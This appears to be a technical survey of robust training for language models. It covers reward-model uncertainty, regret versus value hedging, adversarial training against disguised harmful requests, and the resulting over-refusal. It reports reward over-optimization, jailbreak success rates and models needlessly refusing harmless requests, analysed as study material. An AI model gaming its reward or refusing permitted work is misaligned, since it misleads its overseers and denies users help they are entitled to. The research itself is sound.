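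Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5 and the model can give one of two answers. The first has a mean reward of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 1, so its effective reward is 0.2. The second has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so its effective reward is 0.96. If the starting model gives each answer half the time, it will give the first answer 60% of the time after ordinary KL-penalized training on the means, but 18% after training on the effective rewards. If the means are right, training on the effective rewards instead of the means lowers the average reward by 0.08, from 1.12 to 1.04.

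The three ensemble rules correspond to different assumptions. As $\beta$ grows, the penalty for changing the distribution constrains the adversary more, and the effective reward approaches the average. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the effective reward becomes the lowest score in the ensemble. If the scores are normally distributed, the effective reward is exactly the average minus $\lambda$ times the variance, with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$.

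This value of $\lambda$ assumes that the same $\beta$ sets both the policy's KL penalty and the adversary's penalty. Hahami and colleagues make the two equal for simplicity, but note that they serve different purposes and need not match. The minus sign is also a choice. If the developer instead averages over the uncertainty in a Bayesian way, treating an answer's chance of being "optimal" as proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, the effective reward becomes $\mu + \sigma^2/(2\beta)$, so uncertainty makes an answer more attractive. Uncertainty about a reward therefore doesn't justify pessimism without a further reason to give low outcomes more weight than high ones. Over-optimization is such a reason, because training favors answers that the reward model overrates.

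The normal formula can also be far too pessimistic. Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer a score of 1 and the other two give it 0:

| $\beta$ | Exact effective reward | Normal formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −0.09 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.98 |

At small $\beta$, the normal formula gives a reward below the lowest score in the ensemble. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it as the default, because the shape of the distribution is hard to estimate from a small ensemble. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71% for an ensemble of five.

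Other methods apply pessimism without a set of separate reward models. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) computes the reward implied by each of several DPO policies and uses the lowest. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) instead penalizes answers whose internal features are unusual for the starting model, since the reward model has the least information about those answers.

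### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

An ensemble reveals an error only if its members disagree about it. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate the two parts of the error. Let $J$ reward models have errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$. Then

$$\text{error variance of the average} = \sigma^2\Big(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\Big), \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho)$$

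When five reward models have uncorrelated errors, their average score has an error variance of $0.2\sigma^2$ and their disagreement is $0.8\sigma^2$. At an error correlation of 0.9, the error variance rises to $0.92\sigma^2$ and the disagreement falls to $0.08\sigma^2$. A penalty on disagreement is therefore weakest when the average score is least reliable. High correlations are plausible because reward models often share training data and architectures.

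Combining the reward models' scores in a different way cannot reveal an error that all the models share. If every model overrates long answers by one point, the scores are the same as they would be if long answers really were one point better. Detecting the error takes outside evidence, such as human ratings or a program that checks the answer. But random noise in a single outside check looks just like a shared error, so Afrin and Shihab propose using two checks with independent errors.

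### The KL penalty as a hedge

Ordinary KL-penalized training already contains a hedge against wrong rewards. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, prove that it maximizes the worst-case average reward against an adversary who may subtract an amount $\Delta(y)$ from the reward of each answer $y$, subject to

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\Delta(y)/\beta} \le 1$$

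The adversary must raise some rewards to lower others. Its most damaging choice against a policy $\pi$ is $\Delta(y) = \beta \log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$, which lowers the reward of every answer that training has made more likely.

In the example with two answers, the ordinary policy gives the first answer 60% of the time. The adversary subtracts 0.09 from that answer's reward of 1.2 and adds 0.11 to the second answer's reward of 1. Both rewards are now 1.11, so changing how often the policy gives each answer would not raise its average reward. The KL-penalized objective also equals 1.11, and the policy's average reward is at least 1.11 under every change the adversary may make.

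This uncertainty set depends on $\beta$ and the starting model but not on where the reward model is unreliable. The adversary can lower an answer's reward by at most $\beta\log(1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$, which is 0.35 for both answers in the example. The first answer's reward has a standard deviation of 1, so there is a 36% chance that its true reward is more than 0.35 below the estimate. The limit is higher for answers that the starting model rarely gives, so a KL penalty protects mainly against overrating those answers and less against errors about common ones.

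In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like early stopping. It kept the policy closer to the starting model, but the held-out reward at any given distance was about the same with or without it, so it didn't raise the peak reward. They caution that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

A KL penalty may also fail when a few errors are very large, a weakness that *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) notes in discussing earlier studies. Suppose the starting model gives some answer one time in a million, and the reward model overrates it by 1,000 points. Raising the answer's probability to 1% adds only about 0.08 to the KL divergence but increases the average proxy reward by about 10. At any ordinary $\beta$, that gain would outweigh the penalty, so training would make the answer more likely.

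### Worst-case value and worst-case regret

Pessimism about absolute reward can make a policy too cautious. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) propose hedging against regret instead. Regret is the gap between the policy's reward and that of the best policy under the same true rewards.

For one prompt, let $\hat r_i$ be the proxy reward of answer $i$ and $\pi_i$ the probability that the policy gives it. The adversary may change the rewards to any $s$ whose total difference from the proxy, $\sum_i |s_i - \hat r_i|$, is at most a budget $\delta$. The two objectives are

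$$\text{value: } \max_\pi \min_s \sum_i \pi_i s_i \qquad\qquad \text{regret: } \min_\pi \max_s \Big[\max_i s_i - \sum_i \pi_i s_i\Big]$$

The adversary minimizes the policy's value by using its whole budget $\delta$ to lower the reward of the policy's most likely answer. The worst-case value is therefore $\sum_i \pi_i\hat r_i - \delta\max_i \pi_i$, and the policy can reduce the penalty only by spreading probability more evenly. To maximize regret, the adversary can instead raise the reward of a single answer, so that the policy loses reward by not giving that answer more often. The resulting regret is largest when that answer has a high proxy reward and a low probability.

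Suppose three answers have proxy rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, and the budget is 0.5. The table shows the best policy under each objective.

| Objective | Chance of each answer (%) | Nominal reward | Price | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedge | 100 / 0 / 0 | 1.00 | – | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Value | 50 / 50 / 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Regret | 70 / 30 / 0 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.59 | 0.21 |

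The 70/30 split makes the adversary's two best options equally harmful. Raising the first answer's reward to 1.5 gives the policy an average reward of 1.29, and raising the second's to 1.3 gives it 1.09. Each average is 0.21 below the best possible in that case. The value-robust policy has a larger worst-case regret than an unhedged policy because it loses so much reward when the first answer turns out to be even better than expected.

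Neither hedge changes the policy until the budget reaches 0.2, the gap between the top two proxy rewards. Just above that, value robustness jumps to a 50/50 split, while regret robustness shifts gradually. At a budget of 0.25, regret robustness gives the second answer 10% of the time, so its price is 0.02, compared with 0.10 for value robustness. With a very large budget, both approach an equal chance for every answer.

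### When the reward model ranks answers correctly

Wang and colleagues prove that regret robustness does at least as well as value robustness when the proxy puts the answers in the right order, even if the sizes of the gaps are wrong. Both hedges use the same budget. The proof has three steps:

1. Value robustness divides the probability equally among some number of top-ranked answers.
2. Regret robustness uses the same number of answers or fewer, and never gives a lower-ranked answer more often than a higher-ranked one.
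3. For any $j$, the top $j$ answers therefore have at least as much total probability under regret robustness. If the ranking is correct, more probability near the top means a higher true reward.

The next table applies the three policies from the example to different true rewards.

| True rewards | No hedge | Value | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.8, 0 (proxy correct) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 1, 0.1, 0 (order correct, gaps wrong) | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
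| 0.8, 1, 0 (top two reversed) | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 0.5, 0.8, 0 (top answer overrated) | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

When the top two answers are in the right order, not hedging works best, followed by regret robustness and then value robustness. When they are in the wrong order, value robustness works best and not hedging works worst. Regret robustness comes second in both cases, which makes it a compromise for a developer who doesn't know whether the ranking is right.

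The theorem is therefore weaker support for regret robustness than it first appears. It assumes that the proxy ranks every answer to a prompt correctly. If that were true, moving probability toward higher-scoring answers would always improve true quality, and the over-optimization that the hedge is meant to prevent would not occur.

Wang and colleagues also compare upper bounds on the methods' regret, without assuming a correct ranking. The bound for value robustness depends on how much probability the best policy gives to answers that the reward model's data covers poorly. The bound for regret robustness depends on how much plausible policies differ on those answers. This second bound is smaller than the first when the policies have similar weaknesses, but it can be larger in other cases.

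### Testing regret robustness on a language model

A language model has too many possible answers to list, so Wang and colleagues implemented the regret objective by modifying GRPO, which already samples several answers to each prompt. Their method adds a bonus to the proxy reward of answers that score well but are rarely given by the policy. The simpler version gives the whole bonus to one sampled answer. The best-performing version divides it among the sampled answers and uses a budget that grows as the policy moves away from the starting model.

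The policy was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small model with half a billion parameters. A separate reward model was the held-out judge, and the proxy agreed with it on 85.7% of pairs. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is an older reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a second model to predict rewards. All scores are improvements over the starting model, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Peak held-out reward | KL divergence at the peak |
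|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 27.2 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 38.8 |
| Ensemble, average | 0.94 | 33.3 |
| Ensemble, average minus variance | 1.00 | 36.2 |
| Value robustness | 0.79 | 33.3 |
| Regret robustness, simpler version | 1.17 | 29.1 |
| Regret robustness, best version | 1.43 | 32.5 |

Compared with GRPO, value robustness lowered peak held-out reward by 0.48 and the simpler regret version lowered it by 0.10, while the best version, which includes the two refinements, raised it by 0.16. These results fit the theory's prediction that value robustness is too cautious. They don't show that the regret objective alone improves on ordinary training, because the simpler version did worse than both PPO and GRPO.

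Tuning may explain part of this result. Wang and colleagues tried 20 combinations of settings for the version that won, and describe no comparable search for GRPO or value robustness. They used the held-out judge to choose settings and describe only training and validation sets of prompts, so selection may have somewhat inflated the winning score. Comparing peak scores also assumes that the developer can tell when to stop training, which requires a judge better than the proxy.

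The poor results for ensembles are also hard to interpret. The five reward models in the ensemble were built on small language models such as MiniLM and DistilBERT, while the single proxy was built on DeBERTa, so the ensemble's models may have been less accurate. Subtracting the variance raised the peak by 0.06 compared with averaging the same five models, which is a fairer measure of what pessimism added. Wang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 for this test. They used no KL penalty in any run, so the rule $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$ would have given an infinite value.

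Because the experiment has no KL penalty, it also doesn't compare regret robustness with the hedge that developers use most often. Wang and colleagues call the penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits how far the policy can follow a wrong reward but doesn't correct the reward. Their objection is reasonable, but only a direct comparison could show how much correcting the reward adds.

The choice of judge is another limit. The held-out reward model had learned from human preference data and also supplied the labels for fine-tuning the proxy, so any mistake the proxy learned from those labels would count as good quality in the evaluation. The methods could rank differently under human ratings or with a larger policy.

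The benefit also depended on the quality of the proxy. With a proxy that agreed with the judge on only 73.6% of pairs, over-optimization was more severe and the methods' results differed more. With one that agreed on 95.2%, the methods performed similarly, so a developer with a reward model that good would have gained little from any of these hedges.

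## Adversarial training and its cost on ordinary requests

Adversarial training protects against hostile inputs, whereas the methods described so far protect against preferences or rewards that turn out to be wrong. During training, an algorithm searches for changes to an input that make the model fail, and the model learns to withstand them. This training can make the model worse on ordinary, unaltered inputs.

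Researchers first studied this cost in image classifiers, where changes too small for people to notice can cause a confident wrong answer. The training problem is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\, \mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big]$$

where $x$ is an image, $y$ is its correct label, $\theta$ stands for the classifier's parameters, and $\Delta$ is the set of changes the adversary may make. This is robust optimization again, with an adversary that alters each image separately. The price of robustness is the accuracy that the classifier loses on unaltered images.

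### When no classifier can have both

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a simple task in which the trade-off is unavoidable. The label is +1 or −1. One strong feature, also +1 or −1, matches the label 95% of the time. Each of the other features is weak, a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean shifted very slightly from zero toward the label. With 10,000 weak features and a shift of 0.03, any one of them is nearly useless for predicting the label, but their average has the same sign as the label 99.9% of the time.

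An adversary who can shift every feature by up to 0.06 can turn a lean of 0.03 toward the label into a lean of 0.03 away from it, which gives the average the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. A classifier that relies on the average is nearly perfect on ordinary inputs but nearly always wrong under attack. The shift hardly changes the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time in both conditions.

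No cleverer classifier escapes the conflict. If the strong feature is right with probability $p$, a classifier with an ordinary error rate of at most $e$ has an accuracy under attack of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,e$$

When $p$ is 95%, this limit is $19e$, so a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack. The numbers work out as follows:

1. On ordinary inputs, the strong feature is wrong 5% of the time. It then conflicts with the weak features, which lean toward the correct label.
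2. A classifier with 99% accuracy is wrong on at most 1% of inputs, so it can side with the strong feature in at most a fifth of these conflicts.
3. Under attack, the weak features lean toward the wrong label. They conflict with the strong feature on 95% of inputs, and now the strong feature is right.
4. These conflicts look exactly like the ordinary ones, so the classifier again sides with the strong feature in at most a fifth of them. A fifth of 95% is 19%.

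On the remaining 5% of attacked inputs, every feature indicates the wrong class. A classifier that predicted the opposite of what they all indicate would make far more errors on ordinary inputs.

Each point of ordinary accuracy that the classifier loses raises the limit on its accuracy under attack by 19 points, until both reach 95%. The trade-off is unavoidable but good, because the robust classifier has higher overall accuracy once attacks make up about 5% of inputs.

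More data would not remove this conflict, because it is part of the task itself. On real images, adversarial training raised ordinary accuracy when there were few training examples, most clearly on handwritten digits, because the altered images acted as extra training data. With the full datasets, it lowered ordinary accuracy, and stronger adversaries lowered it more.

### Making the balance a parameter

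A classifier can fail under attack for two reasons. It may already be wrong about the unaltered image, or it may be right about an image so close to the boundary between classes that an allowed change pushes it across. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) splits the error under attack into these parts, the natural error and the boundary error. Its training method, TRADES, has a term for each:

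$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}(x,y;\theta) + w\max_{\tilde x}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\tilde x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x)\big)\Big]$$

$p_\theta(x)$ is the classifier's probability for each label, and $\tilde x$ ranges over the allowed alterations of $x$. The second term does not depend on the correct label and penalizes any change in the prediction when $x$ is altered. Setting $w=0$ gives ordinary training. Raising $w$ pushes the decision boundary away from the data, which usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs.

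TRADES splits robust error into natural error and boundary error, and makes the balance between them adjustable. The split doesn't prove that reducing one error must increase the other, because it would also hold for a classifier where both are zero.

### Why real images may not force a trade-off

Such a classifier may exist for real images. According to *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), the distance between images from different classes in four datasets is much larger than the alterations researchers usually allow. If any two images with different labels are at least $2r$ apart, an image altered by less than $r$ is still closer to its own class than to any other, so a rule that picks the nearest class is always right. The task from Tsipras and colleagues has no such gap, because the same input can occur with either label.

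This proves that a robust and accurate classifier exists, but not that training will produce one. Using the nearest-class rule requires knowing where all the images of each class lie, including those missing from the training data.

More data can reduce the loss of ordinary accuracy from adversarial training. In a curve-fitting problem, *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) found that the gap in ordinary error between robust and standard training shrank as the sample grew. The extra examples did not need human labels. In robust self-training, a standard model trained on a few labeled examples labels many more, and the robust model trains on all of them. This nearly eliminated the gap. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) proved that robust self-training removes the trade-off in linear regression without noise. On CIFAR-10, a collection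 of small photographs, it improved both ordinary and robust accuracy compared with plain adversarial training.

These results seem to contradict Tsipras and colleagues, who found that the gap appeared as the training set grew, but both can be true. When data are scarce, adversarial training helps by reducing overfitting. With more data, the standard classifier does better. With far more, the robust classifier may catch up, unless the task contains a real conflict like the one between the strong and weak features.

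In practice, the gap has not closed. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues that the hard part is learning robust classifiers that also work on new data, and stresses the role of the amount of training data. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) still says that making models robust often reduces their ordinary accuracy. It recommends relying on features that cause the label rather than ones that merely correlate with it. That helps when conditions change, but when they stay the same, the model loses whatever accuracy the other features provided.

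### From images to harmful requests

An image classifier should keep the same label when an image changes slightly. For a language model, the altered input is a harmful request that someone has disguised. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that the model has to avoid harmful answers whatever the prompt. It should also keep answering harmless requests, and adversarial training can make it worse at this.

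A typical method has three parts. An inner search starts from a harmful request and looks for a version to which the model would give a harmful answer. To save computing time, many methods alter the numbers that represent the text inside the model instead of the words. An outer update then makes the harmful answer less likely and a refusal more likely. Finally, an anchor penalizes the model for changing its behavior on harmless prompts. Hu and colleagues' objective combines all three:

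$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful } x}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\, \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{harm}}\mid x+\delta)}{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{refuse}}\mid x+\delta)}\Big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless } x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)\Big]$$

In TRADES, the weight is on robustness. Here $\lambda$ is on ordinary behavior, so a larger $\lambda$ means less hedging.

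Hu and colleagues argue that earlier methods search hard around a small, fixed set of harmful prompts and miss most of the ways people could phrase them. Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), uses a separate language model to generate varied prompts for each harmful answer, then runs the usual search around each prompt. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B. A harmful request counts as broken if any attempt with any of five attacks succeeds. The harmless requests come from XSTest, a benchmark of safe prompts that look unsafe. MMLU tests general knowledge.

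| Training | Harmful requests broken (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100 | 66.0 | 63.8 |
| Continuous adversarial training | 88 | 46.4 | 63.7 |
| Latent adversarial training | 94 | 44.4 | 61.9 |
| DAT | 36 | 46.4 | 63.9 |

All three defenses lower the share of harmless requests answered by about 20 points, but DAT provides far more protection. Continuous adversarial training runs the same search as DAT on a fixed set of prompts, so the difference in protection comes from the prompts. Raising the number of generated prompts per harmful behavior from 1 to 16 cut the success rate of the strongest attack from 54% to 22%, while the share of harmless requests answered stayed near 40%. On Qwen2.5-14B, DAT lowered the share of broken requests to 18%, compared with 93% for continuous adversarial training, but the model trained with DAT answered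 fewer harmless requests (46.4% compared with 54.4%).

MMLU scores barely moved in any of these tests. A developer who checked only general knowledge would conclude that the hedge was nearly free.

### Learning from the model's own refusals

DAT's outer update trains the model toward one prescribed refusal. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (ASD; Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) instead trains it toward the outputs of a frozen copy of itself. The model answers the disguised request, while the copy is given the original. At each point in the answer, training moves the model's next-token probabilities toward the copy's. Because the copy usually refuses the original request, this can move the model back toward refusal even partway through a harmful answer. The same training anchors the model on harmless prompts, where it and the copy are given the same text.

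They repeated the cycle of search and training five times on Qwen2.5-14B and seven times on Llama-3-8B, and tested the released DAT models under the same conditions.

| Model | Training | Harmful requests broken (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Original | 100 | 84.0 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DAT | 44 | 50.0 | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ASD | 14 | 31.2 | 78.2 |
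| Llama-3-8B | Original | 100 | 80.0 | 63.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | DAT | 47 | 42.4 | 63.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | ASD | 8 | 44.0 | 63.3 |

ASD increased refusals of ordinary requests by 52.8 points on Qwen and 36.0 on Llama. Akhondzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the final models still refuse many ordinary requests, and that stable multiple-choice scores don't rule this out. On Qwen, ASD protected better than DAT but refused more ordinary requests. On Llama, it did better than DAT on both measures, but half of the anchor prompts there were harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, while Qwen's were ordinary conversation. Akhondzadeh and colleagues also chose the seventh Llama cycle because it had the lowest attack success on the test requests, which biases the reported 8% attack success rate downward. The rate was 14% after the ninth cycle and 16% after the tenth.

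Results from different papers are hard to compare. Hu and colleagues found that DAT reduced the share of harmless requests Llama answered by 19.6 percentage points. In the ASD tests, the drop was 37.6 points, mostly because the original model answered 80.0% of harmless requests in those tests, compared with 66.0% in Hu and colleagues' tests. Attacks on Qwen trained with DAT succeeded for 18% of requests in one paper and 44% in the other. A stronger implementation of a single attack explains most of that difference.

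### What the harmless-prompt anchor does

A model can trivially satisfy the half of the objective that covers harmful requests by refusing everything. Akhondzadeh and colleagues showed how quickly training reaches this solution by removing the anchor for one cycle on Llama-3-8B. They ran the same test with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate one written refusal for each request.

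| Training, one cycle | Harmful requests broken (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ASD with anchor | 98 | 75.6 |
| ASD without anchor | 1 | 0.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning with anchor | 51 | 40.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning without anchor | 4 | 1.2 |

The anchor prevents total refusal, but after one cycle it also leaves ASD with almost no protection. This test shows only that the anchor moves the model to a different point on the trade-off, not that it improves the trade-off.

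The tradeoff is more gradual in later cycles. On Llama, with the settings used for the main results, the share of broken requests fell from 93% after the first cycle to 34% after the third, while the share of harmless requests answered fell by 13.2 points. Between the fifth and seventh cycles, the share of broken requests fell only from 23% to 8%, but the share of harmless requests answered fell by nearly as much as before, 12.8 points. As in the portfolio problems discussed earlier, the last gains in protection came with the largest loss of harmless answers per point gained.

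Giving more weight to harmless prompts during training can greatly reduce unnecessary refusals with little loss of robustness. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) train a model to refuse through several independent internal signals, so that suppressing one does not disable refusal. When they raised the weight on harmless prompts from 0 to 2 on Gemma2-2B, average compliance with harmless requests rose from 40.8% to 94.5%, while average attack success rose only from 0.1% to 1.8%. Most of this trade-off occurred at weights below 1.

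Two features of the setup help explain the good result. The training data included 200 prompts from XSTest, so the models were trained on the same kind of safe but suspicious-looking request that appeared in the test. Also, half of the compliance score came from ordinary instructions, which defended models rarely refuse. On XSTest alone, the change in compliance across the five models ranged from a 2-point gain on Qwen2.5-14B to a 26-point drop on Llama-2-7B. With only 50 test prompts, 2 points is a single answer. Coalson and Hong calculate a success rate for each attack and average the results, so their rates are not comparable with the stricter ones in the tables above.

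### Training on corrected mistakes

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, and *AdvChain* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that small mistakes in these steps can grow until a safe analysis ends in a harmful answer or a helpful one ends in a refusal. The paper attributes this to safety training that shows only flawless reasoning, so models never learn to recover from mistakes. Its 1,000 training examples contain deliberate mistakes followed by corrections. In 800 of them, the reasoning starts to justify a harmful request and then stops, and in the other 200, it starts to refuse a harmless request and then answers it.

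The table compares AdvChain with other kinds of safety training on DeepSeek-R1-7B. The harmful requests are disguised ones from WildJailbreak, and the harmless ones are again from XSTest.

| Training | Harmful answers (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 26.0 | 16.8 |
| STAR-1 | 17.3 | 42.0 |
| SafeChain | 24.0 | 28.8 |
| UnsafeChain | 19.3 | 24.8 |
| RealSafe-R1 | 4.8 | 66.4 |
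| AdvChain | 9.0 | 18.0 |

AdvChain refuses only 1.2 percentage points more of the harmless requests than the original model. RealSafe-R1, trained on 15 times as much data, is safer but refuses two-thirds of them. AdvChain lowered the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, from 51.3% to 49.3%, a drop of less than one problem. The score on an easier mathematics test rose slightly.

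AdvChain therefore handles ordinary requests better than conventional safety training does, but this is not evidence that min-max training does them little harm. Despite its name, AdvChain trains on a fixed set of examples and never searches for the worst input. Its advantage may also come partly from including the 200 harmless examples at all, rather than from the corrected mistakes in them, because conventional safety data consist mainly of refusals. Zhu and colleagues varied the mix and found the usual tradeoff, in which more corrected temptations reduced harmful answers and more corrected hesitations reduced needless refusals.

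### Adversarial training without harmful prompts

*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) keeps the inner search but changes the behavior being trained. Qwen3-8B was trained to disagree with 66 statements from personality questionnaires, such as "I insult people," while an adversary disturbed its internal activations. The training data contained no harmful requests and no harmless-prompt anchor. Training stopped after 30 steps, when the model's general ability began to decline.

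Attack success fell to nearly zero. On a benchmark of 1,000 harmless prompts that seem toxic, the original model refused 53%, the personality-trained model 66%, and a model with latent adversarial training 99%. The latent adversarial training used 4,947 harmful prompts and 165,297 harmless ones, so even a very large set of harmless prompts did not keep the model from refusing nearly everything on the benchmark.

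The 99% figure is probably not typical of latent adversarial training. The Llama-3-8B version answered 44% to 60% of XSTest prompts in tests by Hu and colleagues, Akhondzadeh and colleagues, and Coalson and Hong, though those prompts are easier and the base model is different. The 13-point worsening under the personality method is more informative because it compares a model with its own starting point. It also shows that the method makes the model more cautious, either as part of how it works or as a side effect.

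In one of the control experiments, training on shuffled or irrelevant statements also eventually lowered the attack success rate, but only by severely damaging the model's general ability. Attack success rates can therefore fall because a model has become less capable.

### Costs of the objective and costs of the approximation

Some of these losses would remain even if training solved the min-max problem perfectly. If a disguised harmful request is indistinguishable from a harmless one, the model must treat both the same way. Only more information, such as the purpose of the request, could prevent the remaining losses.

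That part is probably small on the benchmarks above. XSTest consists of prompts that people recognize as safe, so a model that understood them well enough could answer them all without helping anyone do harm. After ASD training, Qwen refused 68% of the prompts containing a word with both a violent and an innocent meaning, up from 8%. One of these was about how to end a Python process, which nothing in the objective requires the model to refuse. Coalson and Hong's results also suggest that most over-refusal is avoidable, since their model regained 53.7 points of compliance while attack success rose by 1.7 points.

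Most of the harm to ordinary requests therefore seems to come from how training approximates the objective. The most visible shortcut is training the model on prescribed refusals. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues sampled 100,000 answers to harmful requests from the DAT version of Qwen, 99.66% were the same sentence. Training had made that sentence more likely and other refusals much less likely. If an answer had already begun to comply, the DAT version mostly produced broken text, while the ASD version often returned to a refusal. On Llama, the DAT version returned to an explicit refusal more often than the ASD version did.

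Template refusals explain this rigidity better than they explain over-refusal. On Qwen, ASD gave varied refusals but still refused more harmless requests than DAT. A third version, trained with DAT and then two cycles of ASD, kept a single template in 99.89% of its answers. Attacks broke it 1% of the time, compared with 14% for ASD alone, and it answered slightly more harmless requests (35.2% compared with 31.2%).

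The quality of the training text matters too. When Coalson and Hong replaced responses written by the model itself with fixed ones from other sources, attack success nearly doubled and compliance with harmless requests fell, so the lower compliance brought no gain in robustness.

The inner search can also be too broad. Hu and colleagues limited the number of search steps but not the size of the changes to a prompt's internal representation. A large enough change may produce a representation that matches no real text, or one that matches a harmless request. Training the model to refuse in these cases would prepare it for inputs that cannot occur or teach it to refuse harmless requests. Hu and colleagues did not test whether a tighter limit would reduce over-refusal.

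Anchors often cover too little. Ordinary conversation rarely contains words like "kill" or "attack," so an anchor built from it includes few of the requests that a defended model is most likely to refuse by mistake. Akhondzadeh and colleagues propose testing anchors made of harmless prompts that contain alarming words.

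## Why hedging can turn into needless refusal

Shortcuts in training seem to cause most of the needless refusals described above, but hedging itself also favors refusal. A developer who hedges compares the worst outcome of each choice. Refusing may leave an ordinary question unanswered, while helping may contribute to an injury or a crime. The loss from refusing looks small and has a clear limit, so a policy that considers only worst cases refuses, however unlikely the harm from helping is.

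Training objectives can also fail to count what users lose when a model refuses. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues removed the harmless-prompt anchor, their model stopped answering harmless requests. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model that refuses every prompt would be harmless but useless.

### The refusal threshold

Counting the user's loss gives a less extreme rule. Let $p$ be the chance that a request is harmful, $B$ the cost of refusing a harmless request, and $H$ the cost of helping with a harmful one. Refusing then has an expected cost of $(1-p)B$, and helping has an expected cost of $pH$. The standard principle, which Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out for classifiers, is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. The model should therefore refuse when $pH > (1-p)B$, or

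$$p > \frac{B}{B+H}$$

If helping with a harmful request is 100 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the model should refuse whenever the probability of harm is above 1/101, or about 1%. It should then refuse even a request that is 98% likely to be harmless.

Now suppose the developer worries that the estimate of $p$ may be up to one percentage point too low, and adds a point to every estimate before applying the rule. Even a request with an estimated $p$ of zero then counts as 1%, which is just above the exact threshold of 0.99%, so the model refuses every request.

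| $H/B$ | Threshold, no hedge | Threshold, one-point hedge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 49% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 8.1% |
| 100 | 0.99% | below zero (refuse everything) |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | below zero (refuse everything) |

The same hedge hardly matters when harmful help and needless refusal are about equally bad. When harmful help is much worse, the threshold for refusing is so low that a small allowance for error is enough by itself to reach it.

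Hedging can greatly increase the loss. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful and the model cannot tell which. Answering them all produces one harmful answer, for a loss of $100B$. Refusing them all produces a loss of $999B$, about ten times as much. If the estimated share of harmful requests were a full percentage point too low, about 11 requests in 1,000 would be harmful. The loss would then be $1{,}100B$ from answering them all and $989B$ from refusing them all, so hedging would reduce the loss by only about a tenth.

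### What the example assumes

The example treats $B$ as the same for everyone. Röttger and colleagues argue that developers can reasonably tolerate some needless refusals for much more safety, because a refusal doesn't obviously cause harm itself. This is plausible when the user can rephrase the question or look elsewhere, but less so when someone needs to know whether two medicines are dangerous together. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of over-refusal research, *Say No Too Often*, that two models with the same over-refusal rate can give users very different experiences. $H$ varies too, since help does less harm if the same information is easy to find elsewhere.

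The hedge in the example is also crude, because it allows the same error for every request. DPO-PRO, the hedge against uncertain preference labels described earlier, lets the adversary change an estimate less as it approaches 0 or 1. An uncertainty set like this with a radius of 0.01 would lower the threshold from 0.99% to about 0.4%, so the model would still answer the requests that look safest. But as before, the hedge would offer little protection when a confident estimate is wrong.

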